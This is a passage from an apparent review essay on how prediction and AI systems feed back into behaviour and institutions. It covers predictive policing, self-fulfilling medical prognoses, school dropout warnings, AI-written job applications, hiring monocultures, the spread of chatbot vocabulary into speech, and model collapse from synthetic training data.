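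The longer records are observational. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months, using automated classifiers to detect signs of emotional involvement, such as pet names or expressions of affection. For most people these signs were rare and either stayed level or declined. They increased in a small minority, but the researchers couldn't tell from the data whether the chatbot or something else in those people's lives was responsible. An increase in such a small group could easily be hidden in an average over a thousand volunteers.

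In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for conversations with invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, which the researchers linked to less contact with people. But only 439 participants returned for the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers corrected for the drop-out statistically, but they did not assign how much each person used chatbots, so people whose friendships were already failing may have relied more on their AI companions.

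A more informative trial would assign people to different chatbots for six months, then take the chatbot away from half of each group and keep measuring both halves. It would also turn memory on for some people and off for others, and compare their messages over time, to see whether the same model replies differently to a user who has changed. Comparing users with people who have never used a chatbot is getting harder, as Zhao and colleagues point out, because there are fewer such people each year. Researchers can still ask regular users to stop for a while, but two weeks without a chatbot may not undo habits that formed over several years.

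## Do predictions change the institutions that act on them?

Police forces use models to predict where crime will occur, hospitals to predict which patients will die, and schools to predict which pupils will drop out. Staff can use these predictions to decide where to patrol, whom to treat and whom to help. Their decisions can change both what happens and what the institution records, and the models use those records to make their next predictions. Simulations readily produce this loop because their designers specify how staff respond, whereas researchers studying real institutions must first find out whether staff respond at all.

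### Drug arrests in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied PredPol's published algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland. Drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than in the rest of the city. Yet a national health survey, matched to Oakland's population, suggested that drug use was about equally common throughout the city. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for each day of 2011 and found that the extra patrols it recommended would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents.

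That result involves no feedback, since the algorithm only reproduced the pattern in its data. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these extra crimes to the next day's data. The gap between predicted crime in targeted areas and elsewhere then grew. But the 20% was an assumption, and no officers used these forecasts on patrol.

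In reply, a PredPol representative told Mic that the company's product does not predict drug crimes because "these can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods". The company preferred crimes such as car theft, which victims usually report themselves. This is a fair objection to applying the Oakland result to burglary, although the distinction between arrests and reports is less clear than it sounds. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum explained that the Oakland data were themselves a version of the police department's crime reports.

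Police strategy also affects records where no algorithm is involved. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) describes how arrests for possessing marijuana in public in New York rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, after the police made minor offences a priority. Policing can also affect how often residents report crime. In a study of 26 American cities, having 10% more officers per head was associated with a 1.54% rise in the rate at which people reported household thefts. In Milwaukee, residents of minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls than expected after officers beat a man, Frank Jude. Ensign and colleagues had suspected that patrols influence reporting, and these cases suggest that police activity can increase or reduce it.

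### Two kinds of map in Los Angeles

The best-known field experiment took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, and instructions to patrol them in any spare time. PredPol's algorithm drew the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst drew them on the others. The officers did not know which method had been used. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

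*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on days when officers used the algorithm's predictions with arrests on days when they did not. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. On the algorithm's days, the total number of arrests in each division was the same or slightly lower, but officers made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes.

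Brantingham and colleagues attribute the doubling to the algorithm finding places with more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were similar in two divisions and lower with the algorithm in the third, at 8.5% against 14.9%. Adjusting for recorded crime is not entirely convincing, because officers in a box can add to its recorded crime as well as its arrests. The researchers also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. In the published version, they disclose that two of them were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

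The null result on ethnicity shows that the algorithm did not make arrests detectably more unequal than the analysts did. The researchers acknowledge that it does not show that either kind of patrol was fair. It also does not test for a runaway loop. The algorithm and the analysts presumably used the same crime records, and whatever officers found on either kind of day became part of the history for both. A bias that built up over months would therefore have affected both sides of the comparison.

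The trial's evidence on crime is only slightly clearer. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts'. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website, calls the difference statistically significant, but Brantingham and colleagues write that the estimates are too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better.

### Crimes that fall and crimes that rise

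*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) uses PredPol data from an American jurisdiction of over a million people, which Jabri agreed not to name. On 20 November 2019, the police there added two types of burglary to the crimes that the software predicted, which moved some of the boxes. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes in the background without sending them to anyone. Jabri could therefore compare places that officers knew the algorithm had selected with places it had selected by the same rule without their knowledge.

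When officers received the boxes, serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, from an average of 9.3. Crime did not seem to move to neighbouring boxes. But calls about gunshots rose by about 0.6 per 1,000, perhaps because officers were near enough to hear the shots or residents saw an officer they could tell. Traffic incidents rose by about 0.8, though this estimate could more easily be due to chance.

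These results matter for the feedback loop because PredPol predicts from past crimes, usually those of the previous year. If patrols prevent burglaries, a box has fewer recorded burglaries and the algorithm becomes less likely to select it again, so the loop corrects itself. If patrols produce more reports of gunshots, the algorithm becomes more likely to send officers back. In Jabri's data the fall was about five times as large as the rise, so the first effect was probably larger, although the estimate for serious crime only just reached statistical significance. A police force that fed traffic offences or drug possession into the same software could get the opposite result.

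The effects on arrests differed by race. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell in and around the boxes, while arrests of Black people did not. Arrests in traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion, rose disproportionately for Black people. No such difference had appeared in Los Angeles, but both groups of officers there had boxes to patrol, whereas Jabri compared having boxes with having none.

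Jabri's study supports the first of the three links, that the output changes something, and shows how the change returns to the software as data. It provides less evidence about whether the police force changed. Nearly half of the boxes in her comparison appeared on officers' maps, or would have, for fewer than six day shifts in nine months. A box that moves so often can alter the records without creating a lasting habit of patrolling one street. Jabri also had no data on where officers went, and inferred their presence from the effects.

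### A prognosis that comes true

Police can prevent a forecast crime by sending officers, but doctors who see a forecast of death may withhold the treatment that would have prevented it. The forecast then comes true and looks accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, explain how this could happen with radiotherapy for people with advanced cancer.

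Suppose a hospital has treated all its patients with tumours. Of 100 with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive for six months, and of 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 do. A model trained on these records correctly predicts survival rates of 60% and 40%. Because the treatment has unpleasant side effects, the hospital decides to give it only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%.

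Radiotherapy helps only the second group, but the records don't show this. Slow-growing tumours barely respond to it, so 60 of those patients would survive without it. Fast-growing tumours do respond, and only 20 of those patients survive untreated. The new rule gives radiotherapy to the patients with slow-growing tumours and withholds it from those with fast-growing ones, which causes 20 additional deaths within six months.

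Hospitals often judge such a model by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In this example the AUC *rises* from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' results are now further apart.

A model's measured accuracy can fall because doctors use it to treat the patients with the worst prognosis. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack, and a drug halves the risk for the high-risk group. If doctors use the model to decide who gets the drug, the treatment prevents 20 heart attacks, but the model's AUC falls because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer together.

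| Example | Group whose treatment changes | Before | After | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy for a good prognosis only | Fast-growing tumours | 40% survive | 20% survive | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Drug for high-risk patients only | High risk of heart attack | 40% have one | 20% have one | 0.70 | 0.60 |

A hospital that kept whichever model had the higher AUC would keep the harmful one and withdraw the useful one. It could avoid this mistake by checking *calibration*, which means comparing predicted rates with actual ones. The radiotherapy model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has made no difference to patients' outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients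 whose outcomes were the same under both treatments.

Retraining would remove this warning sign. A new model would predict survival rates of 60% and 20% and be exactly right, which would make it performatively stable. The newer records would also contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so nobody could learn from those records that the treatment had worked.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that the problem also affects correct predictions, because acting on a prognosis prevents doctors from finding out whether the patient would have died anyway. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* applies the same concern to ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses ECMO to everyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, and the model puts stem-cell transplant recipients in that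 group, the hospital won't notice when ECMO has improved enough to save them.

The radiotherapy and ECMO cases are hypothetical, but they have some basis in practice. Doctors use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer to avoid over-treating people who seem unlikely to benefit. The effect of using a real score depends on whether the treatment doctors withhold because of it would have worked, and observational records alone may not be enough to show that. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to a random selection of doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. They found that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI concentrated instead on predictive performance.

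### Models that spoil their successors' data

Retraining the heart-attack model creates another problem. In the new records, high-risk patients have heart attacks only 20% of the time, because doctors gave them the drug. If the new model doesn't take the drug into account, it learns that these patients are at moderate risk. If doctors then treated only people with a predicted risk above 30%, they would stop treating this group, and its heart-attack rate would return to 40%.

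Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this kind of damage with data from 130,000 critical-care admissions in two American health systems. According to HealthDay (2023), a model that predicted deaths lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after retraining. Specificity is the share of survivors the model correctly predicts will survive, so the retrained model raised more false alarms. Its retraining data included patients who had looked close to death but recovered because an earlier alert had brought them help.

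The researchers also tested what happens when a hospital introduces one model after another, or runs two at once. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical settings* (2023) reports that models for kidney injury and death could impair each other as well as themselves. For example, if doctors act on a kidney warning and save the patient, a separate model's prediction that the patient would die turns out wrong. The study used real admissions but simulated the doctors' responses to the models, so its percentages do not measure the damage in any working hospital.

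Scotland's health service predicts emergency hospital admissions with a score called SPARRA, which could change the outcomes that its later versions are trained on. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the development of the fourth version, which took place while family doctors could already see scores from the third. A doctor who saw a high score might intervene and keep the patient out of hospital. The fourth version could then underestimate how likely such patients are to be admitted without that help. The developers treat this as a practical risk, not as an effect they have measured.

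This effect is hard to measure because a model in use can lose accuracy for many other reasons, including new kinds of patient and changes in how hospitals enter data. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that most studies of accuracy over time have used research datasets, not predictions from models in daily use. Vaid wants hospitals to record which patients a prediction has affected. Developers could then give those patients' outcomes less weight when retraining the model, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests. Like the correction that Ensign and colleagues proposed for police data, this reduces the bias but leaves the model less to learn from.

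### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a yearly estimate of how likely each middle-school pupil was to finish high school on time. The estimates came from the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which used over 40 facts about the pupil and the school, such as test scores, family income and school size. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examines nearly a decade of these predictions, covering more than 200,000 pupils.

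The predictions were good. About 97% of pupils in the low-risk category graduated on time, compared with 70% in the high-risk category and around 90% across the state. To find out whether the warnings had helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off between risk categories. These pupils were much alike, but those on the higher-risk side got a more serious warning. Being in the higher-risk category seemed to raise the chance of graduating by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%. The result was no clearer in schools that actively used the system.

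This result is inconclusive and compatible with a worthwhile benefit, but it limits how much harm the labels can have done. Former pupils told The Markup (2023) that such labels could stigmatise, and one said of children marked as high risk, "you're not even giving them a chance". If teachers had widely given up on these pupils, those just inside the category should have graduated noticeably less often. The interval makes a noticeable net drop in graduation unlikely, at least near the cut-offs, though the warnings could still have helped some pupils and discouraged others. The method would also miss any effect DEWS had on a whole school, such as making teachers more attentive to dropout in general, because pupils on both sides of the cut-off would share it.

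Randomised trials of other early-warning systems also found little effect. One covered 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils, and roughly half the schools received a system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Both trials were probably too short to detect an effect on graduation.

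Perdomo and colleagues suspect that schools lacked the guidance and money to help pupils effectively after a warning. They also question whether schools needed individual warnings. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and among pupils at the same school, characteristics such as test scores did little to help predict who would graduate. By their analysis, giving extra support to whole schools would raise graduation rates at least as much as choosing pupils by their DEWS scores. They assume that help works about equally well for any pupil not already very likely to graduate. The result also depends on how segregated Wisconsin's schools are, and they warn against applying it to a place like New York City.

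DEWS was therefore accurate but had no established effect on pupils. The two facts are connected, since effective help would have made the warnings look mistaken. Evidence for the first link is weak here, and without an effect on pupils, researchers could not trace whether it persisted or returned to the data. The urn model and the hospital simulations assume that someone acts on every prediction, but in Wisconsin it was often doubtful that anyone did.

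### What staff do with a prediction

About two thirds of Wisconsin's school districts regularly logged in to see their scores, and use was higher in poorer districts with low graduation rates. School counsellors mainly used the scores to sort new pupils as they entered high school. The department recommended starting with the high-risk group but did not require it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response, so researchers cannot count how many followed the predictions.

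Police officers had similar freedom. PredPol advised officers to spend about six minutes an hour in each box. In the jurisdiction that Jabri studied, they were to go there between calls and patrol as they normally would, which changed their routine without replacing it. Chicago's police created a new task when they compiled a "heat list" of about 400 people whom they expected to be involved in violence. Lum and Isaac recount how in 2013 a commander visited one of them, a 22-year-old with no violent record, to warn him against committing further crimes.

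Staff may also reject predictions that conflict with their aims. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites an argument by Cowgill and Stevenson that building social goals into a score can backfire for this reason. If a designer adjusts risk scores to make decisions more lenient, officials who want to be strict may stop using the scores.

Hospital staff may start to ignore a model that raises too many alerts. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals have used, is meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that at one large academic centre it missed two thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that poor accuracy in studies like this one might partly reflect successful treatment, but the model cannot have prevented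 much sepsis if staff ignored its alerts.

The opposite problem is *automation bias*, in which people defer to software even when their own judgement would have been right. In breast-cancer screening, American regulators first approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, and screening programmes worldwide adopted such tools. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* reports that almost 20 years later, studies of national registries found no significant improvement in diagnostic accuracy. Incorrect prompts from the software could also reduce the share of cancers that the more discerning mammogram readers detected by up to 14.5 percentage points.

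This is good evidence that predictions affect the people who read them, and that a tool can become part of an institution's routine without improving its results. It does not show that readers lost skill, because they could see the prompts when they made the mistakes. To test for a lasting loss, researchers would have to turn the software off and compare the same readers with colleagues who had never used it. Neither the policing studies nor the Wisconsin study measured whether the institution hired, retrained or reassigned anyone because of a model's predictions.

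## How do AI systems change whole fields of work and communication?

Researchers can't observe a labour market in which ChatGPT was never released. To study a system's effect on a whole domain, they have to estimate what would have happened without it, usually from conditions before it arrived. Other changes in the same years can distort that estimate. Domains are still worth studying because these effects can extend to people who never use the system, such as an applicant who writes her own cover letter but competes with applicants who use AI to write theirs.

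### Applications that anyone can write

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs, and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, analysed about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications. They tested an idea from the economist Michael Spence (1973). If capable workers find it easier than others to write a good proposal, employers can treat a carefully tailored one as a *signal* of ability, even if its text contains little information. A language model makes tailoring almost effortless for everyone, which could destroy the signal.

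To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the writer had read the job post and understood the task. The five criteria about tailoring counted double, and a proposal that nearly copied another by the same worker scored zero on those five. Total scores ranged from 0 to 18. Click data showed how long most workers took to apply after opening a job post.

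Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, scoring one standard deviation higher on how well a proposal was tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering their price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Workers who spent longer on their proposals tailored them more, and this also held among proposals by the same person. By the spring of 2024, the average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, but a standard deviation was worth about $15. The effect of each additional point on hiring had fallen by nearly two thirds. The score also no longer predicted whether the person hired would complete the job successfully. Among proposals written with the job site's own AI tool, those with higher scores had taken less time to write.

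Only 14% of applications in the later period used that tool, though other workers may have used ChatGPT elsewhere. Employers could not see who had used the tool, so a careful proposal written by hand presumably lost value too.

To estimate who loses, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the market without written signals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%. Able workers tended to charge more, and without a way to show their ability they lost jobs to cheaper competitors. Employers were about as well off as before, because they paid less for weaker work.

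These percentages are for a simulated market with no written signals, whereas employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight. The average winning bid fell by about 5% between the two periods, from $113 to $108, but the average of all bids fell by almost as much, so the drop does little to confirm the simulation.

After 2022, language models also altered coding work itself, and the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. Either change could have affected how employers choose. But neither explains why, among workers who used the AI tool, better-looking proposals tended to involve less effort. Language models therefore probably caused much of the decline, through thousands of workers who each had a good reason to use them. This did not require the models to adapt to the market, and the study does not show that data reflecting the change was fed back into them.

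### Many employers, one vendor

Employers also use AI, often from the same few suppliers. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the problem of *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each employer and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements, because its failures are correlated. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in five. All ten will reject the same good applicant about once in ten million cases if they err independently, but in one case in five if they all use the same algorithm.

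The best field evidence comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses its records for 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database by how they played the games. A "do not recommend" rating usually ended the application.

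Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendations. If the decisions had been independent, at the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have got none. Among those who applied for ten, 4% got none, which is also well above chance. Bommasani and colleagues found that, for every number of applications, more people were rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce, after accounting for the positions' different rejection rates.

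Pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so one poor session could count against someone at every employer that used those results. This is a likelier reason for repeated rejections than employers sharing a model. A few did share exactly the same model, but it rarely assessed the same applicant twice.

Some applicants may also have been so weak that any sensible employer would reject them. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms and found the pattern of rejections that independent decisions would produce. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because the researchers designed the invented applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. In a more persuasive simulation, pymetrics ran 939 applicants through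 495 of its models, and even the least successful person received 52 recommendations, so nobody was unsuitable for everything. But applicants would have had to apply for 25 positions to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Buying from different suppliers may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies.

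Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each firm had chosen applicants at random. All the firms used the same job description, so some of those applicants may have been a poor fit. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) adds that correlated biases in language models lead to unequal rates of exclusion.

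Monoculture may not shut more people out of work. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg argued in 2024 that firms still have the same number of jobs to fill. If they all want the same people, most of them must hire someone else once those people have accepted an offer, and applicants with several offers gain more choice. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) also questions whether exclusion rises, and finds a stronger objection to be that monoculture provides less information, since ten separate assessments of an applicant can reveal more than one assessment repeated ten times. On this view, the main loss is that nobody discovers the algorithm's mistakes, which would matter even if the same number of people were in work.

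### Narrower topics in science

Scientists can make correlated choices even when their tools come from different suppliers, if those tools work best on the same kinds of problem. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a classifier to recognise papers that used AI methods, from early machine learning to language models, and checked its results against experts' judgements. The classifier identified about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

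Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior researchers who used it also became project leaders 1.4 years sooner. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt new tools sooner, but the advantages in output and citations remained among people with similar early careers.

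To measure the range of topics, they used a language model to place each paper in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew batches of papers and measured how wide an area each batch covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers, and the gap appeared in over 70% of more than 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that researchers were gathering around popular results without building on one another's work.

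Hao and colleagues found that AI research covers a narrower range of topics than other research, and they describe this as a contraction of science's focus. But their comparison does not show that science as a whole covers fewer topics than before. If AI papers are added to conventional ones, the total range could stay the same or grow. Science would narrow if scientists gave up other topics to work on those that suit AI. That may be happening, given the career rewards, but the study does not track whether individual scientists change topics.

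The most likely cause of the pattern is the supply of data. AI papers were concentrated in areas with plenty of data, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority were almost unrelated to AI use. Both the tools and their users therefore contribute to the pattern, since the tools need data and scientists choose problems the tools can handle. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation. Their evidence on language models is preliminary, and they left out mathematics and computer science.

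### What creators make

People who make posts and videos also respond to ranking algorithms. *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production* describes a field experiment on a video platform with hundreds of millions of users. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues removed a random 15% of the most popular creators from some users' recommendations for eight days. Those users watched 1.34% less and uploaded 2.71% more videos. The researchers think that seeing many popular creators makes the competition look too strong. People who watch less also have more time to film, so the mechanism is uncertain, but the random assignment leaves little doubt that the recommendations caused the change.

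*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports an experiment with 4.9 million Twitter users. For two weeks, the platform ranked some users' posts higher, which brought them more likes, replies and shares. The extra reactions led users to post more and spend more time on Twitter. Each additional reaction added about 8 seconds over the next two weeks for the average user, and over two minutes for the most responsive 1%. A small group of highly responsive users may therefore account for much of the change in what a platform offers.

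Mummalaneni and colleagues' experiment shows what happens when a platform favours some people's posts over others', but they point out that boosting everyone equally would leave the order of posts unchanged. The effect on individuals therefore can't simply be multiplied by the number of users to give the effect on the whole platform, and the same limit applies to domains generally.

Both experiments measured how much people produced, but not what they produced. Evidence on content comes mainly from internal Facebook documents about the company's 2018 decision to favour posts that provoked comments and other interactions. *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (Political Wire, 2021) reports that company researchers found publishers and political parties were making their posts more outraged and sensational. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that some European parties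 told Facebook they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform. If so, the ranking also affected voters who had never used Facebook.

Facebook replied that partisan divisions had a much longer history, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. That is true, but it does not address a party's own account of why it changed a particular policy. Politicians, however, may find it convenient to blame an algorithm for a decision they wanted to make anyway. Without comparable parties that faced the old ranking, nobody can say how much of the shift Facebook caused.

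### Chatbots' words in human speech

Language offers a clearer test because researchers can count words and date the changes. Early versions of ChatGPT used "delve" far more often than people did. The word soon spread through scientific abstracts, but many of these may contain text pasted from a chatbot, so unscripted speech is better evidence that people have adopted a word themselves.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, transcribed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged spontaneous. The latest version of their study runs to April 2026. They identified the words ChatGPT favours by having GPT models edit human texts and comparing the results with the originals. For each favoured word, they built a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids,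 which matched the favoured word's frequency over time before ChatGPT's release. The estimated effect is the gap between the word and its control after the release.

| Podcast category | Use of "delve" 13 to 18 months after release, compared with control | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

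Yakura and colleagues tested whether ordinary language change could explain the increase. They repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had appeared at each of 28 earlier dates, and growth in the use of its typical words did not speed up at those dates. The effect was also concentrated in the words most typical of ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, 28 of the top 36 became more common, and the pattern was much weaker when the researchers shuffled the scores for how typical each word was. "Boast" and "meticulous" are also unrelated to AI as a subject, unlike "prompt", which people now need to talk about chatbots.

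*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise of AI-associated words in unscripted English, but stresses that many had been growing more common before 2022. Chatbots may have amplified an existing trend. The earlier growth means that chatbots were not the only cause, but it is compatible with the podcast results, since a word that is already spreading can start to spread faster.

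An experiment confirms that a chatbot can pass on its vocabulary directly. Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary. But the experiment tested people only minutes later, so it doesn't show whether the change lasts. People also pick up words from human partners to a similar degree.

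The podcasts can't show where each speaker got a word. Some hosts may have learned "delve" from ChatGPT and others from colleagues or articles, so the spread to people who never used a chatbot is plausible but unmeasured. To trace it, researchers would have to follow speakers for years and record what they read and how they talk.

Such changes can reverse, as the fall of "delve" shows. Its use fell as the press and social media made it notorious as a mark of AI writing, and speakers seem to have started avoiding it. Newer GPT models also favour it much less, which Yakura and colleagues attribute partly to OpenAI's reaction. If they are right, a change in people's attitudes influenced the next model and so corrected the loop. "Showcase", "boast" and "meticulous" attracted less attention and have remained more common.

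### The loop through training data

Changes in people's behaviour can also become training data for a system. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describes a short-video platform that reminded users to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the campaign. According to Luo, users liked the promoted content, and the recommender learned from their reactions to show more of it.

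Much of the training data for language models comes from the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, 2026) estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of the web pages that crawlers can collect contained text that AI had written or edited. They analysed 5.1 million pages and corrected for AI-detector errors. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. It was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones, so developers who favour well-linked sites will collect less AI text.

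One risk of training on AI-generated text is model collapse, in which models lose the rarer parts of the original data. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the best-known study, by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024), which found that indiscriminate training on AI output causes "irreversible defects".

Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 100 sentences. A model learns that frequency exactly and writes 100 new sentences, which are the only training data for the next model. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word, in which case no later model can produce it. If each new model is trained this way, the chance that the word has vanished after five rounds is about 73%. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists this sampling error with two others: the model may not be flexible enough to represent the data, or training may fail to find the best fit. All three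 errors accumulate from one generation to the next.

If developers instead keep the original sentences and add each round's output to them, the word can't disappear, and after five rounds it is still in at least 1 of 600 sentences. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, a 2024 reply to Shumailov cited in *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), proposes accumulating real and synthetic data in this way. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse follows when synthetic data completely replace real data, but argues that keeping even 1% of real data makes a qualitative difference. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability also depends on how good the first model was and how the amount of training data changes.

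Including human data in training may not prevent all the harm from synthetic data. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Even a model that doesn't get worse with each generation can therefore gain less from additional data than it would from human text alone.

Leading models have continued to improve as AI text has spread across the web, so the general decline some people feared has not happened. Developers even produce synthetic text on purpose. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) examined large training runs that mixed natural text with rephrased web pages and generated textbooks. It covered only a single round, so it can't show what builds up over many. A model can also get better at mathematics while its prose becomes more uniform. On the narrower question of uniformity, *Dream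 machine* (2026) calls the published evidence "mixed" and notes that most companies have not disclosed how much AI text they filter out of their training data.

Filtering AI-generated text out of training data can't remove AI influence that has already passed through people. A podcast host who said "delve" in 2024 produced human speech, so even a perfect AI detector would let it through. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that the usual remedies for model collapse assume a human baseline free of AI influence, which may no longer exist. They also worry about a "monoculture of advice", in which people who consult similar chatbots about their health, money or relationships make increasingly similar decisions, and those decisions shape the data for later models.

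This loop need not end in collapse, because people add their own experiences and sometimes reject what they have learned from a chatbot. Varied prompts, personalised systems and models from different cultures could also weaken the loop. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite controlled studies which found that generative AI can improve one person's stories or ideas while making different people's work more alike. They point out that nobody has yet studied what happens when that more uniform work is used to train the next model.

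## Which of these changes should be prevented, and how?

A change can be large and lasting without doing harm. Teachers and therapists try to change people, and a collision alarm is useful only if drivers react to it. Krueger and colleagues see no reason to prevent changes in preference that come from good arguments or evidence. A rule against all reinforcement effects would therefore forbid much of what people want from these systems.

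When a system has a clear purpose, designers can judge a change by whether it serves that purpose. A collision alarm makes its own predictions false by preventing crashes, as intended. The radiotherapy model in the hypothetical hospital became more accurate because more patients died, which defeats the purpose of a hospital. This test works for many effects on institutions, as long as people agree on the purpose. A police force might aim to match patrols to crime, to reduce crime overall or to treat districts equally, and a change in patrols can serve one of these aims and undermine another.

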